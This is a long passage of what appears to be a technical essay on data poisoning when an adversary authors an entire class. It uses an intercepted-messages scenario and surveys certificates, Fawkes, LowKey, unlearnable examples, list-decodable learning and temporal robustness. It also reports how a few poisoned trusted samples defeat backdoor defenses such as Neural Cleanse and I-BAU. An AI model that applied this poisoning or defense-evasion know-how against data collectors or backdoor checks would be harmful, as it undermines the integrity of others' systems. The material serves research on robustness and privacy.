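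Suppose each group has 60 members, each of whom wrote 100 messages from one account. The collector suspects only the members of the tenth group of acting together. It creates 60 partitions, puts one member of each of the other nine groups in every partition, and puts all of the tenth group's messages in a single partition. The tenth group therefore influences only one vote out of 60. If 50 models attribute a message to the ninth group and six to the runner-up, the tenth group's messages could have reduced the lead by at most two votes. Predictions about the other nine groups are therefore well protected, however many messages the tenth group writes.

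But only one of the 60 models was trained on the label "tenth group". When a message from the tenth group arrives, at most one model classifies it correctly, and the other 59 assign it to one of the other nine groups. The result of the vote will almost certainly be wrong, possibly with a lead large enough to be certified.

Spreading the tenth group over more partitions gives it more votes, but it also gives the group more influence:

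| Partitions with messages from the tenth group, out of 60 | Most votes that can name the tenth group | Lead needed to protect a prediction about another group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | More than 2 votes |
| 10 | 10 | More than 20 votes |
| 20 | 20 | More than 40 votes |
| 30 or more | 30 or more | No lead is large enough |

With 20 partitions, the vote might name the tenth group correctly if the other 40 models scattered their votes among the other nine groups. A certificate could still protect predictions about those nine groups if the models agreed strongly, but it could not cover a prediction of the tenth, because all 20 votes for it would come from models that learned the label from the group itself.

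Partitioning by author is more useful when only some members know about the interception. The leadership's 1,500 messages would come from 15 accounts. If the collector puts one account from each of the ten groups in each partition, the leadership influences 15 votes out of 60, and any prediction with a lead of more than 30 is safe, including a prediction of "tenth group". Hashing the messages individually would spread the same 1,500 messages over all 60 partitions. The collector doesn't need to know who the leaders are. Once 30 of the 60 members know about the interception, no lead is large enough, so the limit is again half of the class. The collector also has to be sure that each account belongs to a different person, since one leader with 30 accounts would have the same influence as 30 leaders. The collector can also partition by time instead of by author, which limits an adversary who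 started late or stopped early.

Privacy guarantees can count authors too. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, use a form of differential privacy that limits the influence of each user instead of each sample. In its simplest form, their certificate covers any number of adversarial users below

ln(A/B) / (2ε),

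where A and B are the model's average confidence in the most likely and second most likely labels. If these are 90% and 5% and ε is 0.5, the result is 2.9, so the prediction is safe against two users. Xie and colleagues found that the certificates tolerated fewer adversaries when users' data differed more, because the model was less accurate. A class with a single author is an extreme case of such differences. If the tenth group counts as one user and ε is 1, its entire class can raise the model's average confidence in the label "tenth group" from 1% to at most 2.7%.

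### A separate model for the suspected group

The vote fails to name the tenth group because the models trained without that group's messages outvote the one trained on them. The collector can avoid this by not combining the models' answers. Instead, it trains one classifier on the 54,000 messages from the other nine groups and a separate detector that decides only whether a message comes from the tenth group. The detector is trained with the tenth group's messages as positive examples and the other groups' messages as negative ones.

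The nine-way classifier is then the same whatever the tenth group wrote. This guarantee is stronger than a certificate because it covers every prediction and any number of messages, and it requires no partitions or noise. The detector can identify the tenth group without relying on a vote.

The guarantee holds only if the system reports the two answers separately. If the tenth group imitates the ninth during training, it can make the detector respond to the ninth group's messages too. A system that reports only the more confident answer may then let the detector override a correct answer of "ninth group". Analysts who see both answers at least know that the two models disagree. They will see such disagreements often, because the nine-way classifier must choose one of its nine groups even for a message that the tenth group wrote.

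The collector must also know which group to suspect. If any of the ten could be the adversary, the collector needs ten detectors, each trained on only one group's messages and perhaps some unrelated text. A detector for the ninth group can't use the tenth group's messages as negative examples without giving the tenth group influence over it. Without those examples, it never learns what distinguishes the two groups, and may accept any message about the same subjects in the same dialect.

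Neither arrangement provides a guarantee about the tenth group's own detector, which has learned only from messages that the group chose to send.

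## Experiments in which a whole class was altered

A detector without a guarantee may still work in practice. The closest evidence comes from privacy research, where people alter every photo of themselves so that face recognition built on those photos fails, which means some classes in these experiments contain no unaltered samples. Altering a whole class can leave a model almost unable to recognize it, but a collector can often undo the damage by using a better model on the same photos.

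### Privacy tools as poisoning attacks

Companies copy photos from the internet to build face recognition systems. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) reports that one of them, Clearview AI, collected more than three billion photos without the consent of the people in them. Researchers call a person who alters their own photos (the subject) the attacker and the company (the collector) the defender, because the altered photos are poison from the company's point of view.

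All the photos labeled with one person's name form a class, so someone who alters every one of them has a class share of 100%. The usual measure of the alteration's success is the protection rate, the percentage of new, unaltered photos of the person that the collector's system fails to recognize. These might be frames from a street camera, which the person cannot alter.

### Fawkes and LowKey

Suppose Alice wants to post photos without helping a company train a system to recognize her. Fawkes searches a public dataset for a person whose face a neural network represents very differently from hers. It then makes small changes to the pixels in each of Alice's photos to move the photo's representation toward that person's, within a limit on how visible the changes are. The photos still look like Alice to her friends. A system trained on them learns to associate her name with the wrong representation,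 so it identifies unaltered photos of her as someone else.

This works best if many people are in the system, because one of them has to resemble the real Alice more than the altered photos do. Shan and colleagues found that the protection rate rose from 68% with two people in the system to over 99% with more than six. With many people, the rate was 100% when Fawkes and the company used the same network to represent faces. When they used different networks, it was 95% to 100% after the researchers made Fawkes's network less sensitive to small changes. Fawkes also achieved 100% protection against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ in a test with photos of one of the researchers.

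A larger test gave much worse results. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) point out in *LowKey* that large face recognition systems usually store labeled photos in a gallery rather than training on each person's photos. The systems compare a new photo's representation with those in the gallery and return the closest matches. LowKey therefore changes each gallery photo so that its representation is as far as possible from the original's. It does this for four networks at once so that the changes might also work on other networks.

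Cherepanova and colleagues altered all the gallery photos of 100 celebrities out of 530, then tried to identify the 100 from new photos:

| Gallery photos | Amazon: correct person is the best match | Amazon: correct person is among the 50 best | Microsoft: correct person is the best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

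The column for the 50 best matches matters because police often want a list of suspects rather than one name. Fawkes had almost no effect by that measure. Cherepanova and colleagues criticize the earlier commercial test for using a gallery of only 50 images.

Shan and colleagues also considered whether a company could find the altered photos. They argue that existing poison detection methods assume that poison affects only a small percentage of the training images, whereas Fawkes alters a whole class, "rendering outlier detection useless by removing the correct baseline". The tenth group poses the same problem for distance filters and spectral signatures.

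If the company also has some unaltered photos of Alice, it can look for two clusters in her class, as activation clustering does. In one test, the centers of the two clusters were three standard deviations farther apart than normal for a class. But Alice can make the clusters harder to detect by choosing a person of average dissimilarity instead of the most dissimilar one. The gap then fell within one standard deviation of normal, and the protection rate was still 100%.

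### Unlearnable examples

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the model something easier to learn than the images' real content, whereas Fawkes moves a class to the wrong place. The method adds faint noise to images so that a model can predict their labels from the noise alone. To make the noise, Huang, Ma and colleagues train a network for a few steps, adjust the noise to reduce the network's error, and repeat. No pixel changes by more than 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

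A new model trained on images with this noise soon has an error close to zero, so further training teaches it little about what the pictures show. The model then fails on new photos, which don't contain the noise. The noise can be different for each image or the same for a whole class. When Huang and colleagues altered every training image in CIFAR-10, accuracy on new images fell from 95% to 20% with image-specific noise and 16% with class-wide noise.

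They then altered only the birds, which puts the bird class in the same position as the tenth group. With class-wide noise, the model misclassified almost all new bird photos, but it did about as well as before on the other nine classes and rarely mistook anything else for a bird. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer kind of noise, and accuracy on birds fell to nearly zero, again with little effect on the other classes. If messages behaved like these images, the collector's classifier would assign the tenth group's later messages to the other nine groups, while its results for those nine still looked normal.

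The noise also worked when the altered classes made up a tiny part of the data. Huang and colleagues altered all the training photos of 50 of the 10,575 people in a dataset. A model trained on this dataset recognized new photos of those 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered training images until an already trained network misclassified them, but kept the original labels. A picture of a dog, for example, acquires faint features that the network associates with cats but keeps the label "dog". A model trained on such pictures learns to associate cat features with the label "dog". When the researchers altered all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a model trained on the altered images was right only 6% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 76% when they replaced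 the labels with the classes the original network had assigned to the altered images, so the images did contain useful information about those wrong classes.

A collector might not notice the problem. In one of these experiments, the model correctly classified 99.99% of the altered training images but only 6% of the same images without the alterations. The collector's classifier would probably also score very well on other intercepted messages from the tenth group, since they would have the same artificial features.

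### A few clean samples

These methods become much weaker when part of the class is unaltered. Cai and colleagues altered various percentages of CIFAR-10's training images, chosen at random, so that roughly the same share of every class was affected. They also trained a model on only the unaltered images, to check whether the altered ones did any harm:

| Altered images | Accuracy, unaltered images only | Accuracy, all images, with Huang and colleagues' noise | Accuracy, all images, with the newer noise |
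|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 40% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| 60% | 89.8% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| 80% | 84.3% | 87.2% | 84.7% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 82.9% |
| 100% | No images left | 16.4% | 9.4% |

With the newer noise, accuracy falls by 11 points as the altered share rises from 20% to 90%, and by more than 70 points between 90% and 100%. Most of the first decline comes from having fewer unaltered images. The altered images are nearly useless for training, but they do little harm to a model that also trains on unaltered ones.

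Filtering and clustering start to fail when half of a class is altered because they have to separate trustworthy samples from the rest. Ordinary training doesn't require that separation. Altered and unaltered bird images share the same correct label, so the model can learn both the noise and the real appearance of birds as signs of "bird". By this measure, altering 90% of a class is much closer to altering none of it than to altering all of it.

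Fawkes is more fragile than the table suggests. Shan and colleagues found that its protection rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's photos were unaltered. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues found that a single unaltered photo was enough to break the protection. Their system compared a new photo with a gallery and looked for the closest match, so it needed only one unaltered photo of the person.

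The tenth group's occasional honest messages would be valuable for the same reason, but a distance filter would tend to delete them. One honest message probably helps less than one honest photo, because a photo shows most of a face, while a message about lunch reveals little about how its author discusses shipments.

Alice can compensate for unaltered photos if she also controls another class. Shan and colleagues propose that she open a second account under a different name and post photos there whose representations resemble those of her real face. The training data then contains similar faces under two names. In their test, this kept the protection rate above 87% as long as less than 31% of her photos were unaltered. To do the same, the tenth group would need an account that the collector attributes to someone else.

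### A collector who tries again later

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that these tools can't protect people for long, because once a company has copied Alice's photo, she can't change the alteration, but the company can keep changing its model. The company needs only one model that works, so her alteration has to defeat every model that anyone builds while her face remains recognizable.

The researchers tested this on photos of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one person altered all of their gallery photos, and the researchers measured how often the system misidentified new, unaltered photos of that person. They repeated this for 20 people and averaged the results. The tools worked fairly well against an ordinary model, with error rates of 55% to 77%, compared with 8% for people who had altered nothing.

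The researchers then tested what a company could do if it knew which tools people were using. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so anyone can run them on any photo. The researchers ran them on photos of half of the celebrities and trained the model to give the altered and unaltered versions the same name. This made the model ignore the kinds of changes the tools make. Afterward, people who altered their photos were no harder to recognize than anyone else.

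They also trained a detector on altered and unaltered photos of 25 people, then tested it on 20 others. It found 99.8% of the altered photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered. If a person had any unaltered photos, a company could use such a detector to keep only those. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that the police might also take an interest in people who had tried to hide by altering their photos.

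A company that knows nothing about the tools can simply wait:

- The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, had a substantial effect on only one of the models in the test, which was the one it had been designed against.
- An update in April 2021 fooled one newer model 100% of the time and worked on several others, but failed against MagFace, a face recognition model published a month earlier.
- LowKey, from January 2021, worked on MagFace. It failed against a system that the researchers built from CLIP, a general-purpose image model that OpenAI had released the same month.

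Updating the tool doesn't protect photos already altered with an older version. The second version of Fawkes alone made one model err every time, but that model's error rate was only 6% when people altered half of their photos with the first version and half with the second. For that model, the photos altered with the first version were probably almost the same as unaltered ones.

The more resistant models were sometimes slightly less accurate on ordinary photos, but a company can limit this loss by running its most accurate model first and using the resistant one only when the first model's confidence is low. In the tests, this kept accuracy on ordinary photos at least as high as MagFace's. A company can also avoid the problem by relying on photos taken before the tools existed.

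The experiments used curated photos and protected only one person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. The argument about timing doesn't depend on those details, but it assumes the altered photos still contain the information the company wants.

### Defenses against unlearnable noise

Unlearnable examples have gone through a similar series of defenses and counterattacks. An early defense was adversarial training, in which the trainer keeps changing the images slightly in whatever way most confuses the current model, so that the model can't rely on faint patterns. In Fowl and colleagues' experiment, this raised accuracy from about 7% to 83%. However, adversarial training takes a lot of computation and reduces accuracy on clean data. Fowl and colleagues note that it can lower clean-data accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 48%.

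Cai and colleagues noticed that earlier noise lay mostly in the fine detail of an image, so blurring the images removed much of its effect. Their method, FUSE, spreads the noise across fine and coarse patterns. While designing it, they repeatedly remove a random band of detail and require what remains to work on its own. They then tested several defenses on CIFAR-10 with every training image altered:

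| What the collector does | Accuracy with unaltered images | Accuracy with Huang and colleagues' noise | Accuracy with FUSE noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains normally | 95% | 16% | 9% |
| Removes fine detail | 90% | 24% | 10% |
| Uses adversarial training | 85% | 85% | 11% |
| Reconstructs the images with a second network | 93% | 91% | 12% |
| Removes fine detail and compresses the images heavily | 82% | 82% | 55% |
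| Starts from CLIP and adjusts its last layers | 91% | 90% | 86% |

The older noise now offers little protection against a collector who knows about it. FUSE resists most of these defenses, but heavy compression weakens it considerably, and a model that starts from CLIP learns almost normally. CLIP could classify 79% of the test images correctly before seeing any of the altered images, so it had much less to learn from them.

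*When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this advantage more closely. The researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on altered CIFAR-10 images. With Huang and colleagues' noise, the network reached 62% accuracy, compared with 16% for one trained from scratch. Another kind of noise had almost no effect, with accuracy at 83%, against 84% with unaltered images. As the researchers replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, the noise became steadily more effective. Features learned from other people's photos had apparently allowed the network to learn from the altered images despite the noise.

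Li and colleagues then designed noise to overcome this advantage, using a method called BAIT. For example, BAIT adjusts the noise for "bird" until adding it to a picture of a truck makes the network classify the picture as a bird. Noise strong enough to override a picture's obvious content can also compete with the features a pretrained network has already learned. The noise reduced accuracy to 14%, but heavily compressing the images restored it to 68%, compared with 74% for unaltered images compressed in the same way.

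FUSE and BAIT come from largely the same research group, which tested its own noise mainly against existing defenses. A future collector could design a defense against either method and apply it to images collected years earlier.

The collector can also defend itself by training with different labels. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) reports that noise designed for one set of labels failed when the collector trained a model on another set. The tenth group can guess that the collector labels its messages with the group's name, but it may not know whether the collector also sorts them by member or topic. The same paper proposes noise that doesn't depend on the labels, so this defense may not last either.

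General features are also limited because the collector still needs an honest sample of the subject to compare with. In the face experiment with 50 altered people, Huang and colleagues tested whether the model could tell if two photos showed the same person. It still did this well for the 50, because it had learned from the other 10,525 people how to compare faces. But both photos in each pair were unaltered, so the test relied on having honest samples of each person.

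### From photographs to messages

The recoveries are consistent with the earlier argument that, when a subject writes its whole class, the data alone are compatible with any truth. The companies in these experiments also knew that every altered photo was a real photo with small changes, and that the real face was still there. Rose and Oprea's certificates, which limit how far an adversary can alter each sample, rely on the same kind of knowledge.

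Alice's photos have to look like Alice, or there is little point in posting them. The tenth group's messages only have to make sense to their recipients. They don't have to resemble what the group would otherwise have written, so the photo experiments probably underestimate what a subject could do in this respect. If the group never mentions shipments while the collector is listening, no later model can recover how it writes about them.

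In other respects, the experiments may overestimate it. Software calculated the changes to each photo using networks similar to the target networks, but a group whose members write their own messages would have to invent a style and maintain it across thousands of messages. A simple style might be enough, though. Huang and colleagues found that even random noise could stop a model from learning useful features if every image in a class had the same noise. The model did learn something useful at first, so ending training early partly avoided the problem. A classifier might similarly come to rely on a fixed greeting or an unusual spelling, but these experiments don't test that.

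The collector's strongest defense in the photo experiments was to run the public tools on other people's photos. The collector can't do this with a style that the tenth group agreed on in private. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention that a photo tool could similarly use secret random choices for each user, so that learning to resist one person's alterations wouldn't help with another's. They call designing such a tool an open problem and add that a company could still wait for a better model.

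Waiting for a better model is also less useful with messages than with photos of faces. The argument for waiting depends on faces changing slowly, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a system trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognize them at 30. A group can gain members, take up new subjects and change its slang much faster than that. By the time the collector has a model that can overcome the poisoning in the old messages, the group may no longer write that way.

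## What trusted samples, older records and other sources restore

When a subject writes most of its own class, the collector can recover some of what it loses, but only with information from outside the interception. With a few messages it knows to be honest, the collector can answer questions that it couldn't answer from thousands of intercepted ones. Older messages can also help if the subject wrote them before it knew anyone was collecting its messages.

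### A short list instead of one answer

Once an adversary writes half of a class, no method can guarantee one good answer. Charikar and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can often still return a short list of at most m answers, with at least one guaranteed to be within a stated distance of the truth. This is called list-decodable learning.

Let a be the honest share of the class, so that a = 1 − e. If a is one quarter, the adversary can use the rest to build three imitations of the honest data, each with the same size and shape but a different average. The collector then sees four equal clusters and needs a list of four. A convincing false cluster has to be about as large as the honest one, so the adversary can't add many more, and the list needs only about 1/a entries. Bad samples that don't form a cluster do less harm, because they either lie close to the honest data and barely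 move its average, or lie far away and stand out.

For data whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, Charikar and colleagues can produce a list of roughly 1/a candidate averages. The best candidate is within a distance of the order of

σ × √(ln(2/a) / a)

of the true average. Without the constant factor, which the theorem leaves open, this is 2.9σ when a quarter of the class is honest, 8.6σ at 5% and 23σ at 1%. These errors are large, but they don't grow with the number of dimensions. If 1,000 numbers describe each message and each varies by about σ, a typical honest message is itself about 32σ from the average.

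If 4,500 of the tenth group's 6,000 messages come from members who know about the interception, the list would have about four entries. The collector could center a distance filter on each one and train four detectors on the four filtered datasets. One of the detectors would at least start from roughly the right center, but the guarantee covers the centers and not the detectors. Charikar and colleagues say that their general bound is essentially uninformative when applied directly to a simple linear classifier.

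### Trusted samples that choose from the list

Charikar and colleagues also study what they call semi-verified learning, in which the collector has a few verified samples of the honest data. The collector needs only about log m verified samples to choose among m candidates. Each extra sample cuts the chance that a given wrong candidate fits better than the right one, so ten times as many candidates require only a fixed number of extra samples.

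In the earlier example, 1,000 of the collector's 6,000 messages were false, so it could not tell whether 20% or 40% of the group's honest traffic concerned money. Fifty trusted messages, chosen at random from that honest traffic, would usually be enough to tell. The collector should expect about 10 of them to concern money if the true share is 20%, and about 20 if it is 40%. If it chooses 40% when the count is at least 15, and 20% otherwise, it will be right about 94% of the time.

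A collector without trusted samples can get a similar result by accepting a longer list of candidate answers. Suppose three trusted samples would be enough to solve a problem, and a quarter of the intercepted messages are honest. The collector can draw three messages at random and treat them as trusted. All three will be honest about once in 64 tries, so 300 such draws will almost certainly include an honest set. The collector ends up with 300 candidate answers, one of which is probably good, but doesn't know which.

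### More accuracy from a longer list

The errors in these lists are too large for many purposes. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can make the best entry as accurate as the collector likes. Their result is for bell-shaped data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. To get one candidate within a distance ε of the true average, the list needs about

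L = exp(C × ln²(1/a) / ε²)

entries, where C is a constant. They also prove that no method can manage with a much shorter list. The table shows how the list grows as the honest share shrinks, with ε = 1 and, purely for illustration, C = 1:

| Honest share of the class | ln²(1/a) | Length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 7 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 200 |
| 5% | 9.0 | 7,900 |
| 1% | 21 | 1.6 billion |
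| 1 message in 6,000 | 76 | About 10^33 |

Trusted samples make long lists more manageable, even a list of a billion candidates that nobody could check by hand. Chen and colleagues' method requires a number of trusted samples proportional to ln(L)/ε², which for a fixed ε grows in proportion to the middle column. When the honest share falls from 25% to 1%, the list becomes more than 200 million times as long, but the number of trusted samples rises only elevenfold. Halving the permitted error has a larger effect, requiring 16 times as many trusted samples.

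With the untrusted messages, this number doesn't depend on the dimension. In 1,000 dimensions, a collector that averaged only its trusted samples would need about 1,000 of them to get within a distance of 1.

The result is still theoretical for small honest shares, because the number of untrusted samples the algorithm needs includes a term of exp(L), where L is the list size. At an honest share of 10%, the table's illustrative list of 200 would require around 10^87 messages.

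### Where the information runs out

The honest share can sometimes be very small if each honest source reveals several things at once. In Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, reviewers each answer a random set of r yes-or-no questions from a much longer list. A fraction a of the reviewers are honest, and each of their answers is wrong with probability p. The others can answer however they like. The collector also learns the true answers to a small random set of questions. It can then work out nearly all the remaining answers as long as

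a > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r.

If honest reviewers never make mistakes and each answers ten yes-or-no questions, slightly more than one honest reviewer in 1,024 is enough. Ten such questions have 1,024 possible answer sheets, so if more than 1/1,024 of the reviewers submit the correct sheet, some other sheet must be rarer than average, and the collector can rule it out. Doing this for every set of ten questions leaves only a few substantially different sets of answers to the whole list, and the collector can use the verified answers to choose among them. But if honest reviewers make up 1/1,024 or less, the others can fill in the remaining sheets until all 1,024 are equally common, and a dataset of any size then contains no information.

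With one question per reviewer, the threshold is one half, the same limit as before. The improvement comes from seeing one honest person's answers together. Long intercepted messages might offer a similar benefit, since each can reveal its author's spelling, greetings, sleeping hours and interests together. But mistakes quickly weaken the effect. If honest answers are wrong a quarter of the time, the threshold for ten questions rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 58. The method also needs an enormous number of reviewers, more than the number of questions raised to the power r.

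When the subject writes every message, the honest share a is zero and none of these methods can narrow down the candidates. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, a candidate average stays on the list if the observed data have enough samples everywhere to contain a share a of honest data with that average. When a is zero, every candidate meets this condition. The collector can still learn about the group from trusted samples, but the intercepted messages no longer reduce the number it needs, which returns to 1,000 in the example with 1,000 dimensions.

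### A trusted set with one bad sample

Many practical defenses also rely on a small set of trusted samples, and some stop working if even one of these is bad. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, took five such defenses and mixed a few poisoned samples into the trusted set:

| Defense | Measure | Bad samples in the trusted set | With a clean trusted set | With the bad samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
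| Frequency detector, which looks for poisoned images | Share of poisoned images found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, which looks for models with backdoors | AUROC, where 50% is guessing | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | How often the backdoor still works (97.4% with no defense) | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | How often the backdoor still works (97.4% with no defense) | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
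| MW-Net, which trains on data with false labels | Accuracy (70.0% with no defense) | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

A single bad image made the frequency detector much worse than guessing. MW-Net held up better, losing about nine points of accuracy when a fifth of its trusted labels were false. Both backdoor removers put a reconstructed trigger on some trusted images and retrain the model to ignore it. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two to I-BAU doing this to fewer images, so a few poisoned ones can more easily cancel the effect.

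Some uses of trusted samples are less sensitive to errors in them. In the example with 50 trusted messages, one false message changes the count by at most one, which would rarely change the decision, though five false messages might. A collector that is only fairly sure of its trusted samples is better off using them to choose between two clearly different answers than to train a sensitive detector.

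### Looking for clean samples inside the dataset

A collector with no trusted samples might try to pick some out of the intercepted data. Zeng and colleagues tested whether people can do this by giving 48 inspectors from three data-labeling companies 1,000 labeled images each, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors missed about 8% of the images with only a false label and about 11% of those with both a false label and an altered picture. They missed over 86% of the altered pictures with correct labels, which is close to guessing. They also flagged 9% of the clean images.

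The correctly labeled images are the closest match to a subject's messages. An analyst who knows the group well might notice that something is missing, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the messages.

Automatic methods did no better overall. Zeng and colleagues tested five, including a distance filter and the spectral method, by using each to choose the 100 cleanest images from every class. Many of the results were worse than a random choice. In one test, where 10% of a class was poisoned, one method chose the 100 images closest to the model's representation of a typical class member, and all of them were poisoned. The model had probably learned the trigger as the clearest sign of the class.

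Meta-Sift, the researchers' own method, divides each class into two parts so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. A model trained on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones. Across twelve kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images it chose never included a poisoned one, even when 40% of the attacked class was poisoned. At 50%, roughly 12% to 32% of the images it chose from the affected classes were poisoned, which would be enough to make most of the defenses in the table fail.

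Meta-Sift fails here because it assumes that the larger part of the data is clean. It needs this assumption because a model trained on poison would also do badly on clean data, so a large error shows only that the two parts differ. Zeng and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because an adversary would need to control 200 million image-text pairs to poison half of the data behind CLIP. The tenth group, however, controls all of its class just by writing its own messages.

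### Where trusted samples of a subject could come from

Trusted samples might come from a seized phone, an archive that a former member copied, or old letters that the group's correspondents kept. But the group may have planted the phone, the former member may still be working for the group, and the correspondents may have kept only the letters that interested them.

The theorems assume that trusted samples are independent random draws from the honest distribution, and even genuine material may not meet that condition. Fifty messages from a seized phone have one author and perhaps one subject. If the phone belonged to the group's treasurer, most of the messages will be about money, and the collector in the earlier example would confidently choose the wrong answer. Five messages from each of ten members would be more informative but harder to get.

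Other records can help without containing any of the group's writing. Suppose port records show that the tenth group received 30 containers during months when its intercepted messages never mentioned a shipment. The collector still doesn't know how the group writes about shipments, so it can't train a detector to recognize such messages. But it now knows that the class is missing something, and it can stop treating the absence of messages about shipments as a feature of the group.

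The people the group writes to are another possible source. A supplier who doesn't know about the interception may use plain words in reply to a message in which the group carefully avoided them.

### Records from before the subject knew

The most natural trusted samples are the subject's own older messages. A group that learned about the interception in June could not have written its March messages to mislead the collector, unless it already suspected it was being intercepted. Companies that collect face photos can likewise fall back on those taken before the privacy tools existed.

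Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, turn this idea into a certificate. They limit when an adversary acts instead of how many samples it poisons, using two measures:

- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection.
- Duration is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last.

They assume that the adversary can't set sample dates directly, so every sample it adds, removes or alters must be dated within the period when the adversary was active. It can still hold back an honest sample and release it later.

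Their defense trains one model per period and takes a vote among the most recent k models. Suppose there are 24 monthly models and the adversary started at most six months ago. Only the last six models could have been trained on poisoned data. If 13 of the 18 earlier models predict "tenth group" and the other five predict "ninth group", "tenth group" leads by eight votes. The last six models can't overturn that lead even if they all predict "ninth group". In general, the lead among the earlier models must be larger than the number of models that may be poisoned, although an equal lead can also be enough, depending on how the method breaks ties.

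The proof doesn't depend on the number of poisoned messages. The tenth group could send a million misleading messages in those six months and affect at most six votes. Unlike the earlier certificates that count samples or authors, this one can also protect a prediction of "tenth group" when that group is the adversary. The group is the only author of its class, but it wrote honestly before it knew about the interception. The limit of one half now applies to the models, because the untouched ones must outnumber the doubtful ones. If the group found out more than 12 months ago, 24 monthly models can't certify anything.

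The duration certificate covers adversaries who started early but later stopped, such as a group that kept up an artificial style for one summer. It works best if each model trains on a short period. A three-month attack affects three models if each trains on a single month of data, but as many as 14 if each trains on the past 12 months.

### What older data costs in accuracy

Wang and Feizi tested the method on sorting 191,939 *HuffPost* headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. They used each month's headlines to test models trained on earlier months. With 24 monthly models, the method could certify correct answers for a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. It was slightly less accurate than a single model trained on the latest month, which had an accuracy of 54%.

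Old data was much less useful for some categories than for others. A model trained on the latest month correctly classified 59% of world news headlines, but one trained on the latest 12 months classified 26% correctly. For travel headlines, the longer period raised accuracy from 52% to 62%. News changes faster than travel advice, and a group's messages could resemble either. The group's slang and spelling habits may last for years, but the names of its projects and contacts may not.

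A certificate guarantees only that poison has not changed the result of the vote. If the tenth group has honestly changed how it writes, models trained on its older messages may still agree on the wrong answer. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data, but this also gives an adversary an opportunity. NIST gives the example of industrial control systems, where engineers retrain attack detectors on data from normal operation as the plant changes. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, and the detector later fails to notice a real attack.

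### Knowing when the subject found out

If the collector knew the exact date on which the tenth group learned about the interception, it could train only on messages from before that date and wouldn't need a vote. The certificate is useful when the collector knows only roughly how long ago the group could have found out.

For each prediction, the collector can also calculate how early an attack would have to have started to change the result. An analyst might then learn that poison could have made a particular answer wrong only if the group has been misleading the collector for at least nine months. The analyst can compare that minimum with other evidence, such as the date of a news report that revealed the interception.

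None of this evidence is likely to be conclusive. A news report shows when the public could have learned that the channel was monitored, but the group may have been warned earlier. A sudden change in the group's messages might reveal when it found out, but a careful group could change gradually. A group that has always assumed somebody is listening may never have written an honest message on that channel.

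The dates also need a trustworthy source. When the collector intercepts a message, its own equipment records the time, but the owner of a seized computer could have changed the dates on its files. Wang and Feizi suggest that a collector can date samples by when it first saw them. This is safe, but it would make a ten-year-old archive look newly written. An old copy held by someone else, such as a mail provider's backup, would solve that problem.

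### Many accounts, one author

A collector without older records may look for confirmation in other channels, such as the tenth group's emails, phone calls and public posts. Agreement among these channels is useful evidence only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the group has staged any given channel. If the three chances were independent, the chance that it had staged all three would be 0.1%. But if one office decides what the group says everywhere, the chance is still 10%, and the second and third channels provide no further confirmation.

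Computer scientists know a version of this problem as the Sybil attack, after a 2002 paper by John Douceur. Many systems protect themselves by asking several participants and trusting the majority. Douceur argued that this fails if one party can pose as many participants, and that a system can't reliably prevent this in practice unless a central authority verifies each participant's identity. A system could require every account to do a resource-intensive task at the same moment, but a party with a hundred times the usual resources could still run about a hundred accounts.

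Data collection has the same weakness. Wang and Feizi point out that one attacker may pose as many users, and give this as a reason not to rely on a limit on the number of poisoned samples. Partitioning by author doesn't fix this, because the tenth group's 60 accounts may belong to 60 real people who all follow the same instructions.

Sources are usefully independent if the subject would have to distort the evidence from each one separately. A group can't easily distort evidence from port officials, a supplier and a satellite with one instruction. These sources can still be wrong, and the supplier may be a friend of the group, but their errors are less likely to match. But the collector would expect 60 accounts from the group to agree whether its members were honest or had coordinated a false story.

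### What official guidance says about provenance

Current guidance on training data emphasizes provenance, a record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document advises organizations to use data from authoritative sources where possible, and to record its path in a signed log that nobody can alter without detection. It also recommends checksums, which reveal whether data have changed in storage or transit, and digital signatures on the original data and every later revision.

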